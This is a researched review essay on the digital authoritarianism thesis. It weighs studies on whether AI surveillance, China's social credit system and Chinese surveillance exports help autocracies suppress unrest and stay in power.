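# The Digital Authoritarianism Thesis: Does AI Favor Autocracies?

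## What does the thesis claim, and where did it come from?

Digital authoritarianism is a government's use of digital technology to monitor, control and manipulate its population in order to stay in power. According to the digital authoritarianism thesis, artificial intelligence makes such control cheaper and more effective, so autocracies will last longer, and Chinese companies spread the tools to other governments. An autocracy here is a government that voters cannot remove through free and fair elections. A handful of researchers, mostly at American universities and think tanks, developed the thesis between 2018 and 2020.

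The thesis replaced a hopeful expectation, held by many observers around 2000, that the internet and the mobile phone would weaken dictators. People who can inform themselves and find one another, they reasoned, are harder to rule by force. The hope peaked in the early 2010s with the Arab Spring, when social media helped protesters drive out long-ruling leaders in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, who gave the thesis its fullest statement in *The Digital Dictators* (2020), call that expectation naive. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official who studies technology and repression, said in an interview with the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) that governments learned from the 2011 uprisings how to use the same platforms to blunt protests and track demonstrators.

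### Growth without freedom

Nicholas Wright, a British neurologist who studies AI and politics, argued for the thesis in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018. He began from the view, accepted by most political theorists, that a government could either repress its people and stay poor or free them and grow rich. Some repressive countries grew for a time but eventually stagnated. Wright argued that AI offers large, economically advanced states a way to make their citizens rich while keeping control of them. AI would then be the basis of the first plausible rival to liberal democracy since the Cold War.

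Wright argued that a regime could escape the dilemma through selective censorship. Crude censorship cuts off engineers and traders along with dissidents, whereas selective censorship blocks only the political talk that might damage the regime and lets economically useful information flow. His early example was the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet. He added that governments could also predict who is likely to dissent. A company like Amazon predicts what a customer will buy using data from some accounts and devices, and a government can add tax returns, medical and criminal records, bank statements and camera footage. He also thought that AI might improve central economic planning, but his support for this was little more than the opinion of Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

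Wright hedged more than later readers tend to remember. He noted that large IT projects often fail and that few states have as much money for them as China, whose internal security budget was at least $196 billion in 2017. He saw no guarantee that the model would work in the long run, but thought it only had to look plausible enough for governments to try it, as they had once tried communism and fascism. He also made an economic forecast, which he didn't test, and later writers mostly focused instead on his argument about control.

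Two years later Wright (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms*, explained why AI is particularly suited to surveillance. AI had become good at perception, meaning the recognition of faces, speech and patterns in large bodies of data. Surveillance AI, which is software that identifies or tracks people or flags behavior automatically, applies that skill. It learns best by combining "broad data", which phones and other devices produce in huge volume, with "ground truth" from official records, which serves as labels. Data on a million people's movements reveal little alone, but once police files show which of those people the state has already marked as dissidents, a program can search for the same patterns in everybody else. Wright also named two limits, a poor grasp of context and a need for large amounts of labeled data, and concluded that such systems still required a great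 deal of human labor. Language models have since become far better at handling context.

### From informers to software

*The Digital Dictators* starts from the observation that mass protest has overtaken coups as the main danger to autocrats. Watching a whole population takes far more people than watching a few generals.

By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 regular employees and, by various accounts, between 500,000 and two million informers, in a country of about 16 million. Few dictators can build anything similar. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues put East Germany at one spy for every 66 citizens, and North Korea, possibly the most intense police state in power today, at one for every 40. The ratio was 1 to 10,000 in Chad under Hissène Habré and 1 to 5,090 in Iraq under Saddam Hussein, who would have needed about 77 times as many agents to match the East German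 ratio.

These figures are rough. One in 66 implies about 240,000 spies, less than half the lowest informer count the same authors give, and Feldstein cites 1 percent of the population, or about 160,000. But even by the lowest estimate, East Germany was far more densely policed than Iraq or Chad, which is enough to support the argument. A regime that could never recruit a Stasi can buy software, train a small group of officials to run it, and use it to read messages and track movements without paying an informer for each street.

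Feldstein (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, centers his account on another drawback of manpower. Police and soldiers strong enough to crush the opposition are also strong enough to turn on the ruler. Automated surveillance needs fewer of them, so it lowers both the cost of repression and the risk to the ruler.

Software also changes whom the police target. Indiscriminate repression harms bystanders, which can set off a popular backlash and drive members of the elite to defect. A regime that knows who the organizers are can arrest only them. It can also act against opponents before they can organize, rather than cracking down on a protest under way. Prediction makes this preventive repression practical on a large scale.

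Feldstein expected AI repression to involve less physical harassment, but Kendall-Taylor and colleagues found that dictatorships that increase digital repression also tend to increase torture and the killing of opponents. In their view, police use the software to work out whom to go after in person.

Most people would never get that far, because they would censor themselves. If citizens believe that the state reads everything, they have reason to conform whether or not anyone is reading. Nicholas Wright further argued that people will copy the habits of a "responsible" citizen, and that some will become sincere because people tend to adjust their beliefs to fit their actions. He relied on general research about persuasion and habit rather than evidence about people living under surveillance cameras.

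The remaining part of the mechanism is co-optation, winning people's loyalty with benefits that the government can withhold. Once agencies share their data, a regime can grant or refuse bus passes, passports, jobs and school places person by person. In Venezuela, citizens need a smart card, the "fatherland card", to get health care and subsidized food, and Human Rights Watch has reported that the card may also capture voting history. Regimes monitor officials as well as citizens. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues cite research on Weibo, a Chinese social network, where censors leave up complaints about local corruption because Beijing uses them to see how its local officials are performing.

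### The tools, and the gaps between them

In *The Autocrat's New Tool Kit* (2019), Richard Fontaine and Kara Frederick, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave as much room to propaganda as to surveillance. They expected AI to tailor messages to individuals across whole populations, replace China's thousands of paid online commenters with automated accounts, and produce fake audio and video indistinguishable from real recordings. They also foresaw programs that would use people's writing to rate their patriotism and likelihood of dissent, which they said did not yet exist. Fluent bots and convincing fakes have since become common.

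Frederick's *The Razor's Edge* (CNAS, 2020) is the more useful of the two for understanding how surveillance works. She describes an ecosystem of sensors that collect data, networks that carry it, and processing that makes it usable. Progress in any part makes the others more valuable. More cameras produce more footage than people can watch, faster networks deliver it in time to act on, and AI analyzes it.

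In practice, the parts often do not work together. Frederick reports that Chinese police struggled with incompatible databases from different companies, that telecommunications firms did not share location data with local forces, and that most of the country's cameras had no facial recognition. She argues that these gaps may matter less than they seem to, because people on the street do not know which cameras can recognize faces. This is plausible, but it covers only deterrence. A camera that cannot identify anyone may discourage casual protesters without helping police find those who protest anyway.

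Frederick also notes that China had one camera for every 4.1 people and the United States one for every 4.6, which should discourage judging countries by their hardware. For Frederick, the difference is whether courts, the press and citizens can contest how the state uses its cameras.

Feldstein supplied the vocabulary that much later research uses. Digital repression, in his definition, is the use of information and communications technology to surveil, coerce or manipulate people so as to deter activities or beliefs that challenge the state. He sorts it into five kinds:

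- surveillance
- censorship
- social manipulation and disinformation
- internet shutdowns
- targeted persecution of online users, such as arresting people for what they post

The kinds overlap, since a flood of pro-government posts both misleads readers and buries criticism. They also differ greatly in how much AI they involve. A government can shut down the internet without AI by ordering phone companies to do it. A study that finds an effect of digital repression as a whole therefore does not show that AI has an effect. Feldstein told USIP that results also depend on the state: the tools can transform repression in China or Russia, which have capable security services, but do less in Bangladesh or Uganda, which lack disciplined forces and trained analysts.

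All these writers had in mind Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities have detained a million or more people, most of them Uyghur Muslims. Feldstein describes a police system there, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, that gathers data from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and health, banking and legal records. Algorithms search the data for patterns that might indicate a threat and flag individuals, whom security forces may then detain indefinitely. He thought the system probably produced many false positives, harmless people flagged as threats.

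The case supports the thesis, but less neatly than the theory suggests. Xinjiang's authorities also built police stations every few hundred feet in some districts and staffed them with tens of thousands of agents. Their reported budget for security projects rose from $27 million in all of 2015 to more than $1 billion in the first three months of 2017. Feldstein argues that the same coverage without AI would have cost far more, which may well be right, though he offers no estimate. On this evidence, AI extended a very large police force rather than replacing it.

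### What China's social credit system is

Several of these texts make the same mistake about China, which has no national social credit score for its citizens. Nicholas Wright wrote in 2018 that China's social credit system would compute an integrated grade for every citizen. Fontaine and Frederick repeated a newspaper report of a planned rating for every citizen, and Kendall-Taylor and colleagues described AI that compiles "social credit scores" from bank, medical and criminal records. *China's social credit score*, from the Berlin institute MERICS, describes a system that is fragmented, barely digitalized and mostly concerned with businesses.

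China's social credit system was meant from the start to make companies and people obey existing rules. According to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, it grew out of attempts to deal with counterfeit goods, chains of bad debt and widespread disregard for regulations. Its core is a set of blacklists, and regulators can add names to them by hand. The Supreme People's Court runs the largest, which lists about nine million people who have refused to comply with a court order. Depending on the list, a person may lose access to flights and high-speed trains, or to government subsidies and loans.

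Some Chinese cities do score their residents. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford brief on a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, counts 19 local systems among about 330 cities. The system they examined, in a city of a million people, gives each adult 1,000 points and adds or subtracts points according to 389 written rules. Residents gain 50 points for 300 hours of volunteering and lose 50 for abusing a family member. Neighborhood committee staff report much of the everyday behavior. A quarter of the most severe offenses are political, two thirds of those involve petitioning the local government, and people in the lowest class face police monitoring. But the system relies on clerks applying written rules rather than on an algorithm that monitors the population.

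Beijing has since narrowed these experiments. In 2019 it ordered that local point systems could reward people but not penalize them, and at the end of 2020 it restricted blacklisting to severe violations of law. In March 2025 the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a guideline aimed at a unified national market. According to a LexisNexis summary, an April 2026 plan concerns the credit status of companies. In January 2026, NPC Observer, which tracks Chinese legislation, still listed the national social credit law as not enacted.

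Some of the early writers later corrected their own accounts of social credit. Frederick's 2020 report describes blacklists and "redlists" of the well-behaved, and Wright's report refers to "various social credit systems". The correction removes the thesis's best-known example of AI rewarding and penalizing individuals. It doesn't affect the evidence from Xinjiang, because the police there run a separate system.

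### Three claims in one

The thesis bundles together three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

Domestically, the thesis claims that AI helps autocrats keep power. A rich, well-organized regime is more likely both to buy AI tools and to survive without them, so showing that heavy users survive longer does not establish the claim. Better evidence would compare similar places before and after they acquired surveillance AI, and would show that protest fell or rulers lasted longer for reasons other than money, police numbers or older methods such as internet shutdowns.

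The claim about exports is that Chinese sales spread repression. "You are exporting a system of control," Nicholas Wright told Axios in 2018. The typical product is a safe city system, a package of cameras, software and a police command center for a city or national government. A list of buyers proves that the trade exists, but supporting the claim also requires evidence that buyers became more repressive than they would otherwise have been, and that they could not have bought the same thing elsewhere. Israeli, Italian and American firms sell surveillance tools too.

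The most ambitious claim is that AI helps autocracies more than it helps their opponents or democracies. An autocrat could gain from AI and still become relatively weaker if dissidents gained more from encryption and cheap publishing, or if democracies made better use of AI. Testing this claim means measuring the effects on both sides, including how much false positives and false negatives harm a regime. Nicholas Wright doubted that digital authoritarianism would win over established democracies, and thought the rivalry might even strengthen them. Feldstein saw the greater danger in weak democracies, countries with elections but poor limits on their rulers, where a government can buy cameras to fight crime and later use them against the opposition.

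## Does AI surveillance help autocrats stay in power?

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that a typical dictatorship governed for about ten years from 1946 to 2000, and that the figure has risen to almost 25 years since 2000. Of the 91 dictatorships that lasted more than a year between 2000 and 2017, about 37 collapsed, and the survivors had on average used substantially more digital repression. These figures also support the argument of *The Digital Dictators*, by the same researchers. But when they tested whether digital repression explains the longer tenures, they found much weaker support than the raw numbers suggest.

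### Dictatorships compared

Frantz and colleagues took their list of dictatorships from a dataset that records when each authoritarian regime began and ended. The list is broad and includes Botswana and Singapore as well as North Korea. For digital repression, they used ratings by country experts, collected by the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg. The experts judged how far each government censored, monitored or shut down social media, how far it filtered or shut down the internet, and whether it ran its own social networks. The researchers combined these six ratings into one index.

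None of the ratings specifically covers cameras or facial recognition. An expert might count AI tools under monitoring, but Eritrea and Tajikistan score higher than their technical capacity would suggest. The paper attributes this to basic methods such as shutdowns.

The clearest result is that protest fell when a regime's score on the index rose. Frantz and colleagues compared each regime with itself over time and found that a one-point rise, slightly more than the usual variation in the sample, lowered the chance of any protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points. In an average year that chance was 58 percent. The amount of protest also fell, by roughly 6 to 10 percent. The effect on the chance of protest weakened over the years while the effect on the amount grew, so there is no clear sign that newer tools work better than older ones.

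Comparing a regime with itself over time controls for lasting differences between countries, such as size or history, but not for other things that change at the same time. The study's example is Cambodia, where mass protests followed a fraudulent election in 2013. The government blocked Facebook for a time, set up a unit to watch the internet and gave itself power over telecommunications firms. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute force against the protesters, and the protest count can't show whether the force or the digital controls worked.

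The finding that digital repression and physical violence rise together has a similar weakness. Surveillance may help the police choose targets, as in Egypt, where the authorities planted software on dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures. But a regime might also increase both because it feels threatened. Frantz and colleagues found some evidence against this second explanation: digital repression predicted later violence, but not the reverse. However, both ratings come from V-Dem's experts, and an expert who thinks a country had a bad year may rate it worse on both.

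Whether digital repression is linked to regime survival depends on the comparison. Across different regimes, each additional point on the index was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. This is a large difference, since the average risk was below 4 percent, but it was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When each regime was compared with itself over time, the effect was close to zero, meaning a dictatorship that increased its digital repression was about as likely to fall as before.

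One would expect this if strong regimes buy more tools and would have lasted anyway. The study adjusted for income per person, technical capacity and whether a party or an officer ruled, but it had no measure of how loyal the police and army were. The near-zero result is also inconclusive, because only 41 regimes in the sample collapsed over 17 years, too few to detect a modest effect. Individual cases also differ. Tunisia's old regime had one of the highest scores on the index, just below North Korea and Turkmenistan, but protesters brought it down in 2011.

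The rise in tenure is even weaker evidence. A regime that had ruled for 25 years in 2010 took power in 1985, before the web existed. Saudi Arabia, North Korea and China, all near the top of the index, have had the same regimes since before 1950. Coups also became rarer, which would lengthen average tenure whatever governments did online. They ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only 9 percent of those that fell from 2001 to 2017. Frantz and colleagues do not explain the drop. Closer monitoring of officers may have contributed, but facial recognition arrived too late to account for a trend across the whole period.

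### Facial recognition and unrest in China

A better test would follow one technology within one country, where the regime is the same and only the amount of surveillance differs. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) did this for facial recognition in China and is the most direct test of the claim so far.

"AI-tocracy" combines data on political unrest and government purchases in China. The unrest data covers 9,267 episodes between 2014 and 2020, taken from a global database of news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. The purchasing data comes from nearly three million government contracts in the finance ministry's records, from which the paper identifies purchases by police and other security agencies from facial-recognition companies. For example, a police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system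 in 2018 that had to cover at least 30 million people. The paper then compares prefectures, the level of government below the province, from one quarter of the year to the next.

Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. A simple correlation could mislead, because a booming city may have both more unrest and more money for software. So they used the weather to identify unrest that arose partly by chance. When unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a given city act, and local politics does not cause the storm. A statistical procedure selected the weather variables that best predicted local unrest on such days, from 18 measures and combinations of them. The researchers then examined what the police bought after the unrest that the weather had predicted.

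After unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The weather-based estimate was 0.35 to 0.38. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have reacted to it rather than anticipated it.

The weather-based figure is less reliable than it looks. The procedure divides the data at random, and the published number comes from just one starting point for that division. When the authors tried 100 starting points, the median was 0.241, not far above the simple estimate. Unrest does appear to prompt purchases, but the lower figure is safer to use.

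It is harder to find out whether the purchases reduce later unrest, because the places that buy the most are those that have already had unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked the narrower question of whether weather that favors unrest leads to less of it where the police already own more facial recognition, and found that it does. One standard deviation more AI, counting everything bought up to the previous quarter, cut the effect of such weather by about 25%. The margin of error is wide, ranging from no effect to a cut of about 50% in the simplest version of the analysis.

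Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, unrest fell by at least half. Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce it. Frederick had suggested that cameras may deter people who cannot tell which ones recognize faces, but if that were the main effect, cameras alone should also have reduced unrest. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer new officers a year later, and a larger share of those new officers worked at desks. This fits Feldstein's view that software can replace manpower. Xinjiang fits it less well, because the police force there grew along with the software.

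Still, in a quarter with average weather, more AI made almost no difference to the amount of unrest. It reduced unrest when conditions were ripe for protest, which may be when a government needs it most.

The weather is close to random, but the amount of AI that police have is not. Prefectures with a lot of police AI may differ in other ways that calm unrest. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge this and checked several possibilities. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services had no significant effect, so the result does not simply reflect a modern, well-run local government. Neither past unrest nor local leaders' career ambitions produced the same pattern, and accounting for police hiring barely changed the estimate. These checks make the obvious alternatives less likely, but they do not cover everything a worried local government might do at the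 same time, such as paying informers or settling grievances.

Censorship could also bias the results. If officials who buy facial recognition also censor the local press more heavily, reported unrest will fall even if actual unrest does not. The authors reply that Chinese censors generally leave reports of local unrest alone, that their counts resemble those from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. This reply is reasonable, but it cannot rule out censorship that affects all three equally.

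### From police contracts to better software

The title *AI-tocracy* refers to a loop in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the AI dampens unrest, and the purchases help the sellers develop more AI. To test the last step, Beraja and colleagues followed companies after their first "politically motivated" contract, meaning one from a security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years these companies produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing faster beforehand, and they also gained more than companies that won contracts from other public bodies in places with as much unrest.

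Police contracts can help a company develop commercial products because they bring data as well as money. A company that trains its software on police footage can use what it learns in a product for shops. Nicholas Wright predicted in 2018 that AI would let a repressive state grow rich, and this is some of the first evidence of how that could happen, though it covers only one industry. The study could not establish whether facial recognition drew talent and investment away from other fields.

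Police contracts from quiet prefectures increased commercial software output about as much as those from restive ones, so repression itself may not be the cause. The gain seems to come from having a large government customer with a lot of data, and a democracy can also be that customer. The paper compares it to American military research, which helped produce the internet.

They also report that a politically motivated contract tripled a company's chance of starting to export, a rise of 3 to 4 percentage points. Only about 1 percent of the companies with such contracts had exported anything by 2021. The 7,837 companies in the study made 176 export deals in total, so a few large firms could account for much of the result.

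Beraja and colleagues deny that AI is the main source of China's stability, or that repression is the main driver of its AI industry. They studied one technology in one country with an unusually capable state, and they measured local unrest rather than the survival of the regime.

### Whom the police arrest

A count of unrest doesn't show what the police did to reduce it. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) studied this by examining how Chinese counties spent money and whom they arrested after acquiring an earlier generation of digital surveillance.

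Xu argues that because people under a dictatorship hide their opposition, the government cannot tell the few committed opponents from the many who are merely dissatisfied. It can still keep the dissatisfied from protesting by spending on welfare, schools and farming, but this spending benefits everyone and costs a lot. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper. On this theory, a government with better information should arrest more people and spend less on these programs.

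Xu tested this using the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security built in stages. The earliest stage linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. If someone blacklisted for petitioning the authorities bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. A later stage added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Because counties got the systems at different times, Xu could compare how a county changed after getting one with how other counties changed over the same years.

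Where the early systems were complete, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 4 to 12 percent more than elsewhere, depending on the method. In the counties that piloted the cameras, political arrests almost doubled relative to other counties, though the absolute numbers are small. The average county detained about one activist every eight years, according to a US government database of political prisoners, and the cameras added roughly one more per decade. Arrests on this scale would hardly show up in national statistics, but the theory requires only that the police remove the organizers.

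Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with surveillance, while education spending did not change significantly. The combined shortfall was larger than the increase in security spending, so that increase cannot fully explain it. These results challenge the expectation that autocrats govern better when they are better informed. Xu concludes that surveillance harms citizens through both more repression and fewer public services.

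The evidence on arrests is stronger than the evidence on generosity. Xu treats harvests as a sign of government support for farmers, and grain output grew about 5 percent less in the camera pilots. But a county that is turning into a city would grow less grain even without cameras. Selection may also affect the spending results, because Xu identified the early finishers from a ministry award to about 40 prefectures for excellent work, which probably went to those with better-organized police forces. Before 2006, spending in these prefectures had followed much the same path as elsewhere, which makes selection less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

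Xu mostly studied surveillance that used databases, identity checks and ordinary cameras rather than AI. Facial recognition appeared only toward the end of the period studied. The study shows that identifying individuals changes how a government represses, and AI makes identification much faster. It also suggests that an autocracy can get much of the benefit without AI by keeping a good list of people.

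### Why more repression need not mean longer rule

In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) use a mathematical model to explain why more arrests and less unrest do not always help a regime last longer.

The model has a government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, which determines *S*, the chance that it stops the group before it can organize. The opposition chooses how hard to work at mobilizing people, which determines *G*, the chance that it topples the government if it does get organized. The government falls only if prevention fails and the opposition then succeeds:

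chance of falling = (1 − *S*) × *G*

Better technology makes both opposition and repression easier. Phones and social media help people to organize, and they also help the police to watch them. The government represses more when it expects the opposition to try harder, but the opposition tries less when it expects more repression, because its efforts will probably fail.

Preventive repression therefore always rises with technology. The government has cheaper tools and, if the opposition has become more dangerous, more reason to use them. As a result, *S* always rises too, and fewer opposition movements get started. But *G* can rise or fall, since organizing has become easier but less likely to succeed. Suppose *S* goes from 50 to 60 percent. If *G* stays at 20 percent, the chance of falling drops from 10 to 8 percent. If easier organizing raises *G* to 30 percent, the chance of falling rises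 to 12 percent, even though the government now suppresses more movements.

This helps explain the cross-country results. The V-Dem index covers repression on networks that protesters also use, so protest could well fall without a clear gain in survival. The model's prediction is clearer for surveillance AI such as facial recognition, which Dragu and Lupu say may be of little use to an opposition. When technology helps only the government, *S* rises and the opposition makes less effort, so *G* falls. Both changes make the government safer.

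That conclusion assumes that the tool makes prevention easier, which itself needs evidence. *AI-tocracy* provides some for China. The model also leaves out coups, and no one has used data on AI to test its predictions about survival.

Dragu and Lupu warn that if police stop movements before they form, there will be fewer massacres and mass arrests, and the human rights record may seem to improve. Their later article, *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, suggests that this may partly explain why violent abuses have declined worldwide. That is hard to reconcile with Frantz and colleagues' finding that torture and killings rise with digital repression. Both could be true if surveillance leads to more violence in the short term and less need for it later, but neither study can show this.

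Dragu and Lupu also note that most protests in China involve dozens or a few hundred people and are aimed at local officials. Suppressing these protests helps a ruler, who cannot know which ones will spread, but it could also do harm if the leadership relies on them to learn where officials are failing. Either way, a one-quarter drop in unrest in bad weather does not mean that the risk of losing power falls by the same amount.

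### Police officers and habits

In research described in the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), Han Zhang argues that information alone does not prevent protest, because local police and neighborhood workers have to act on it. Governments have traditionally had few ways to check whether these agents patrol and report as instructed. Zhang says digital technology creates a "two-layer panopticon", in which the state watches its agents as well as its citizens. If Zhang is right, the Chinese results will not carry over easily to the states with undisciplined police that Feldstein had in mind.

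Citizens also adapt to surveillance. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and one another, but that the effect fades as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk of being caught. Something similar may have happened with the Golden Shield. By 2017, police in the counties that piloted the cameras were arresting no more activists than police elsewhere. Xu suggests that the police had already caught most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either idea. Other counties may also have installed cameras, since the pilots were meant to be a model for them. If the police had run out of dissidents, the system was still working, but if people had learned to avoid it, the ruler's advantage lasted only a few years.

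## Do Chinese exports spread digital repression?

Early research mostly counted the countries that used surveillance technology. Feldstein's 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, drew on reports of AI surveillance in 75 countries. In 2020 Sheena Chestnut Greitens, a political scientist writing for the Brookings Institution, counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese surveillance platforms. These counts showed how widespread the trade was, but not whether Chinese firms sell mainly to repressive governments or what effect the purchases have.

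### Who buys surveillance AI

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who also wrote "AI-tocracy", is the fullest record of the trade. They started from the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography, 313 of which described an actual AI deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the firms he had named, and of the surveillance AI companies in a large financial database. The April 2025 version covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, including sales to private companies. China was the largest exporter, but its firms made only 250 of the deals, or about 15 percent, while American firms made 215. China was also ahead of Germany in smart city systems, with 158 deals to Germany's 124.

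Democracies buy more of this technology than autocracies do. Among the 100 largest economies, strong democracies averaged 18.2 import deals each, while autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5. Strong democracies here are countries that score at least 7 on Polity, a scale of political regimes from −10 to 10. They are richer, which probably explains much of the gap.

The two groups differ more in which suppliers they use. Chinese firms made 26 percent of the deals in autocracies and weak democracies (2.2 of an average 8.5), against 9 percent in strong democracies. Beraja and colleagues tested this difference by adjusting for the size of each economy and its distance from China, and by comparing surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robots and genomic products. On this comparison, Chinese firms were 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or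 weak democracy than to a strong democracy, though the margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 42 points. Neither American firms nor China's exports of other advanced goods showed this pattern.

American firms' withdrawal from these markets may explain part of the Chinese tilt, but not all of it. IBM, Microsoft and Google have all restricted their sales, starting with Microsoft in 2018. Among deals made before 2018, the tilt was already about 17 points, though that estimate is less certain. Chinese aid didn't explain which countries bought, either. The data come largely from company announcements, so they may miss sales to dictators that American firms kept quiet. However, the researchers did find American press releases about such sales, including one to Kuwait, and leaving the United States out of the comparison changed little.

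Autocracies and weak democracies also tend to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a deal in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in strong democracies, or for surveillance AI from the United States. Chinese arms sales followed the same pattern, but Chinese investment in construction did not. This matches their earlier finding that police in China bought facial recognition after unrest. However, the surveillance AI result is barely statistically significant, and yearly data can't show whether the unrest or the deal came first.

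### What happens after the purchase

Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Of the 21 countries with above-median imports in such years, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 below the median, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

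Beraja and colleagues suggest that imports and institutional decline "may be joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control". They do not claim that the cameras damaged the elections. Their results for American exports support this reading, because autocracies and weak democracies that imported American surveillance AI during unrest saw about as large a decline as those that imported Chinese technology, though the estimate is less precise. Rulers who have decided to tighten control apparently buy surveillance technology and weaken elections as part of the same effort, and they can get the technology from more than one country.

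Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, tried to isolate the effect of the equipment itself. They studied 153 projects by Huawei, a Chinese company and the world's largest supplier of telecommunications equipment. The projects took place in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017 and were worth about $1.6 billion.

For each country that received a Huawei project, Carter and Carter estimated how its digital repression rating would have changed without the project. They first modeled how ratings moved over time in countries of the same type, autocracy or democracy, that had no recorded Huawei project. They then used at least five years of data from before the recipient's project to measure how closely its rating had followed those movements, and projected the rating forward. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and projected ratings. They also adjusted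 for protests, coups, elections, income and access to electricity.

The ratings come from V-Dem's country experts, as in the study by Frantz and colleagues. For projects worth at least $1 million, which is close to the median, the average changes were as follows:

| V-Dem rating | Change in autocracies | Change in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | +0.40 | +0.08 |
| Internet shutdowns | +0.43 | −0.13 |
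| Social media monitoring | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Arrests for political content online | +0.21 | −0.18 |

All four changes are statistically significant in autocracies, and none is in democracies. Carter and Carter estimate that the first three increases in autocracies equal 20 to 25 percent of the difference between the average autocracy and the average democracy, and that the increase in arrests equals about 10 percent. The effects took a year or two to appear and then held steady or grew. Ten years after a project began, the increase in shutdowns had reached about 35 percent of that difference.

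The difference between autocracies and democracies is clearest for shutdowns and filtering. It is weaker for social media monitoring, the rating closest to surveillance. There, the estimate for democracies is half that for autocracies and too imprecise to rule out a real effect, so the failure to find an effect in democracies doesn't show that there is none.

Most of these projects had little to do with AI. Communications projects, mostly telecommunications networks, made up 90 percent of their value, and energy projects made up nearly all the rest. Huawei's networks generally include "middleboxes", devices that inspect internet traffic and can block websites. Researchers have documented them in 72 countries and found that at least 18 of those countries use them for censorship. Such equipment, rather than AI, would explain why filtering and shutdowns rose so much. Carter and Carter expect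 safe city systems to do more harm than projects such as computer training for students, but they could not compare the two because Huawei keeps its contracts secret.

The study is the best evidence that Chinese exports increase digital repression, but it has two gaps. First, the method accounts for a country's past, but not for a government that decides to crack down in the same year it signs the contract. Some of the estimated effect may therefore reflect the pattern that Beraja and colleagues describe, in which imports and repression rise together. Second, Carter and Carter showed that wider internet and telephone access did not have the same effect, but they did not compare Chinese equipment with another supplier's. A government might have increased repression as much with equipment from Ericsson or Nokia.

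Relying on expert ratings is a smaller problem. Experts might assume that a country with many Chinese projects is repressive. But Chinese aid, weapons and loans had no similar effect on the ratings, and scores from Freedom House, an American organization that rates political liberties, gave much the same results. Experts could still have reacted to news about Huawei in particular.

### Why the two studies disagree about buyers

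Carter and Carter also found that populous countries, poor countries and countries that already received Chinese aid were more likely to get Huawei projects. Once they controlled for such factors, it made no difference whether a country was an autocracy or had recently had a coup attempt.

This is compatible with a tilt in facial recognition exports, because the products are different. Almost every poor country wants a cheap telephone network, and Huawei's equipment can cost as much as 30 percent less than its competitors'. Facial recognition is a more specialized purchase, and a government that fears protest has a particular reason to want it. The two studies also measure instability differently, one by news reports of unrest and the other by coup attempts.

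They also classify regimes differently. Beraja and colleagues group weak democracies with autocracies, whereas Carter and Carter count many of them as democracies. By Carter and Carter's definition, democracies received about 55 percent of the value of Huawei projects. That figure depends heavily on Indonesia, which received $391 million. Without Indonesia, autocracies received nearly 70 percent. Freedom House rated only one of the top 20 recipients, Costa Rica, as fully free, according to *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of the research from Stanford's CDDRL. A large part of the trade therefore goes to weak democracies, the countries Feldstein worried about most.

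### What the buyer brings

Feldstein's later book, *The Rise of Digital Repression* (2021), attributes digital repression mainly to conditions inside the country that practices it. Drawing on fieldwork in Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia, he stresses how repressive a government already is, who leads it and how capable the state is. If he is right, Chinese firms mostly serve demand that would exist without them. He also describes several governments that imported the tools but struggled to use them, so a list of sales overstates what buyers can do.

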